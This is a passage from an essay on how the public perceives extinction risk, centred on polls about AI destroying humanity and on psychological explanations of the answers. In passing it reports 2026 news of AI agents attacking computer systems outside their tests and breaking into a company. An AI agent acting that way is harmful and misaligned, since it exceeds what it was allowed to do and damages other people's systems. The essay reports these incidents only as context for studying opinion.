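People may also believe that governments are already helping. The median participant thought the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and should spend 11 per cent. Two per cent of world income is well over a trillion dollars. Ord estimates that the true figure is below the $60 billion that people spend on ice cream, so the public seems to think prevention gets more than twenty times as much money as it does. This mistake could easily lead to inaction, though it has nothing to do with the probability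 of extinction, because a person who believes the authorities are spending a trillion dollars a year on a danger has less reason to write to her representative about it.

Randle and Eckersley's 2013 survey allows a rough comparison of all three kinds of neglect. Participants who thought humanity was more likely to be wiped out tended to be more concerned about global issues, but the correlation was only .26. They were no more likely to support action. Of those who put the chance of humanity's end at 50 per cent or higher, 77 per cent agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life", compared with 78 per cent of the others.

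The pessimists were more likely to agree, by 60 per cent to 44, that the outlook for the world is bleak and that people should therefore put themselves and their loved ones first. This is consistent with Pinker's worry that expecting doom makes people give up, but the pessimists may have been agreeing mainly that the outlook is bleak.

### Polls on artificial intelligence

In 2024, few British adults named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. That summer, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 58 per cent of the public would name climate change, 42 per cent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent pandemics, 25 per cent asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9 per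 cent AI or robots. In an earlier study, 7 per cent of Americans and 11 per cent of Dutch respondents named AI unprompted.

People choose AI more often when they see it on a list than when they have to name causes themselves. In 2023 the polling company YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, and 17 per cent picked AI. The difference is more striking because respondents seem to have picked only about two causes each, and climate change, pandemics and cosmic events all got lower figures from the list than from free recall. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

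People often give high estimates when asked directly about AI. In an earlier American survey by Elsey and Moss's organisation, Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. Self-selected groups can give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate after the event was 70 per cent, but the question also covered severe loss of human control and assumed that nobody would impede AI development. Published medians for the danger from AI range from 1 in 30 million to 70 per cent, depending on who answers and how the question is worded.

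Polls for news organisations usually offer answers in words rather than numbers. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts this with another result from the same poll, that 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and asks how such a belief affects people who keep using chatbots. The contrast is fair, but giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, so using one is weak evidence that someone's answer was insincere.

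Between July and September 2026, newspapers reported several incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems outside their tests. From 13 to 15 September, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico, asking how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought this outcome almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

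These add up to the 63 per cent reported in the headlines, but some of the coverage changed what the figure meant. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", although most of them had chosen a stronger answer. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents an estimate of risk as fear. Someone can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of it, like the laboratory technician who accepted a figure of one in a hundred and felt nothing.

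The two polls offered differently worded answers, so the change from 53 to 63 per cent doesn't establish that worry rose over the year. A person who puts the chance at 10 per cent could sensibly call it a moderate risk in one poll and "not very likely" in the other. Counting only the people who saw a significant risk or near-certainty in 2026 gives 37 per cent, and worry has apparently fallen. The public's reaction to the incidents is unknown without two polls in the same words.

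Even with matching polls, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the incidents. While Public First was polling, the news was full of warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive had just called for slower development. An insider's warning is testimony that people may reasonably take into account, and it works differently from a frightening example.

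Of Public First's respondents, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Support for a pause was higher among 2024 Democratic voters (58 per cent) than Republican voters (44 per cent), although 17 per cent of each group thought destruction almost certain. At least 15 per cent of all respondents saw a moderate risk or worse but did not support a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were hopeful about what AI would do for science and worried about jobs.

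That mixture of hope and worry is consistent with the affect heuristic, which implies that people who see great benefits in AI should see little risk. The heuristic is about how each person's answers relate to each other, which poll totals don't show. If half the country loved AI and thought it safe, and the other half hated it and thought it deadly, a poll would find the public both hopeful and afraid, even though each person's view fit the heuristic.

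The Yahoo figures come a little closer to a test. If chatbot users were as pessimistic as everyone else, at least 38 per cent of them both found chatbots helpful and thought AI likely to destroy humanity. Many people would then have remained afraid even though they found chatbots useful, but the users polled might equally have been calmer than average.

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reads the Politico figures as a sign of deep hostility to AI, from hate to fear. If people dislike AI for taking jobs and therefore rate it as more likely to kill everyone, the affect heuristic is raising their estimates, and Yudkowsky's worry about enthusiasts would apply to a smaller share of the public than of his mailing lists in 2006. But the article treats opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as separate reactions to AI, which counts against the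 idea that a single bad feeling is behind both. Researchers could test this by repeating Finucane and colleagues' experiment with one text on AI's uses in medicine and another on lost jobs, asking about extinction before and after.

### Remembered limits and vivid stories

If Kates is right that people treat the worst event they have lived through as the worst possible, estimates of the chance of extinction in these surveys should be close to zero, and lowest for dangers that have never killed many people, such as AI. News of an AI agent breaking into a company should make people expect more break-ins, but not make them think that AI could kill everyone. If people instead judge by vivid examples, real or fictional, their estimates should be high for catastrophes that films and newspapers often portray, and should rise after a burst of coverage and fall again when it ends.

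Most of the percentages support the idea that vivid examples shape people's sense of risk. In October 2025 half of Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity, though it had not yet caused any catastrophe that people could remember. But the open-ended answers from 2024 are hard to reconcile with that idea. After forty years of films about murderous machines, nine in ten Britons listed three ways humanity could end without mentioning AI. Pandemics came only third, a few years after Covid-19 had killed millions, so the most recent disaster does not dominate people's thinking either.

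Comparing age groups might have distinguished the two ideas. People born before 1946 had lived through a world war or its immediate aftermath and the whole of the Cold War, so they should have had the highest upper bound. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, only 14 per cent of them gave extinction at least an even chance, compared with 28 per cent of people born from 1978 onwards. But the older group may have concluded, from watching the world survive its worst war and forty years of nuclear weapons, that it usually survives such dangers.

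A defender of the perceived upper bound can still reply that people give high percentages only because someone asked, and that the answer of 1 in 15 million is closer to what they believe. The institute's two surveys are consistent with this, but also with people having no belief about the number.

An experiment could improve on the existing polls. Researchers could compare people who have just watched a film about murderous machines, people who have just been reminded of a real break-in by AI agents, and people shown neither. Everyone would estimate the chance of another break-in, of an AI disaster that kills a thousand people, and of extinction, with half of each group answering in percentages and half in odds. If the real break-in raised only the first estimate, Kates's flood-plain residents would be a good model for how people think about AI. If the film raised all three, that would support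 Pinker's view. Asking everyone again six months later would show how long the effect lasts.
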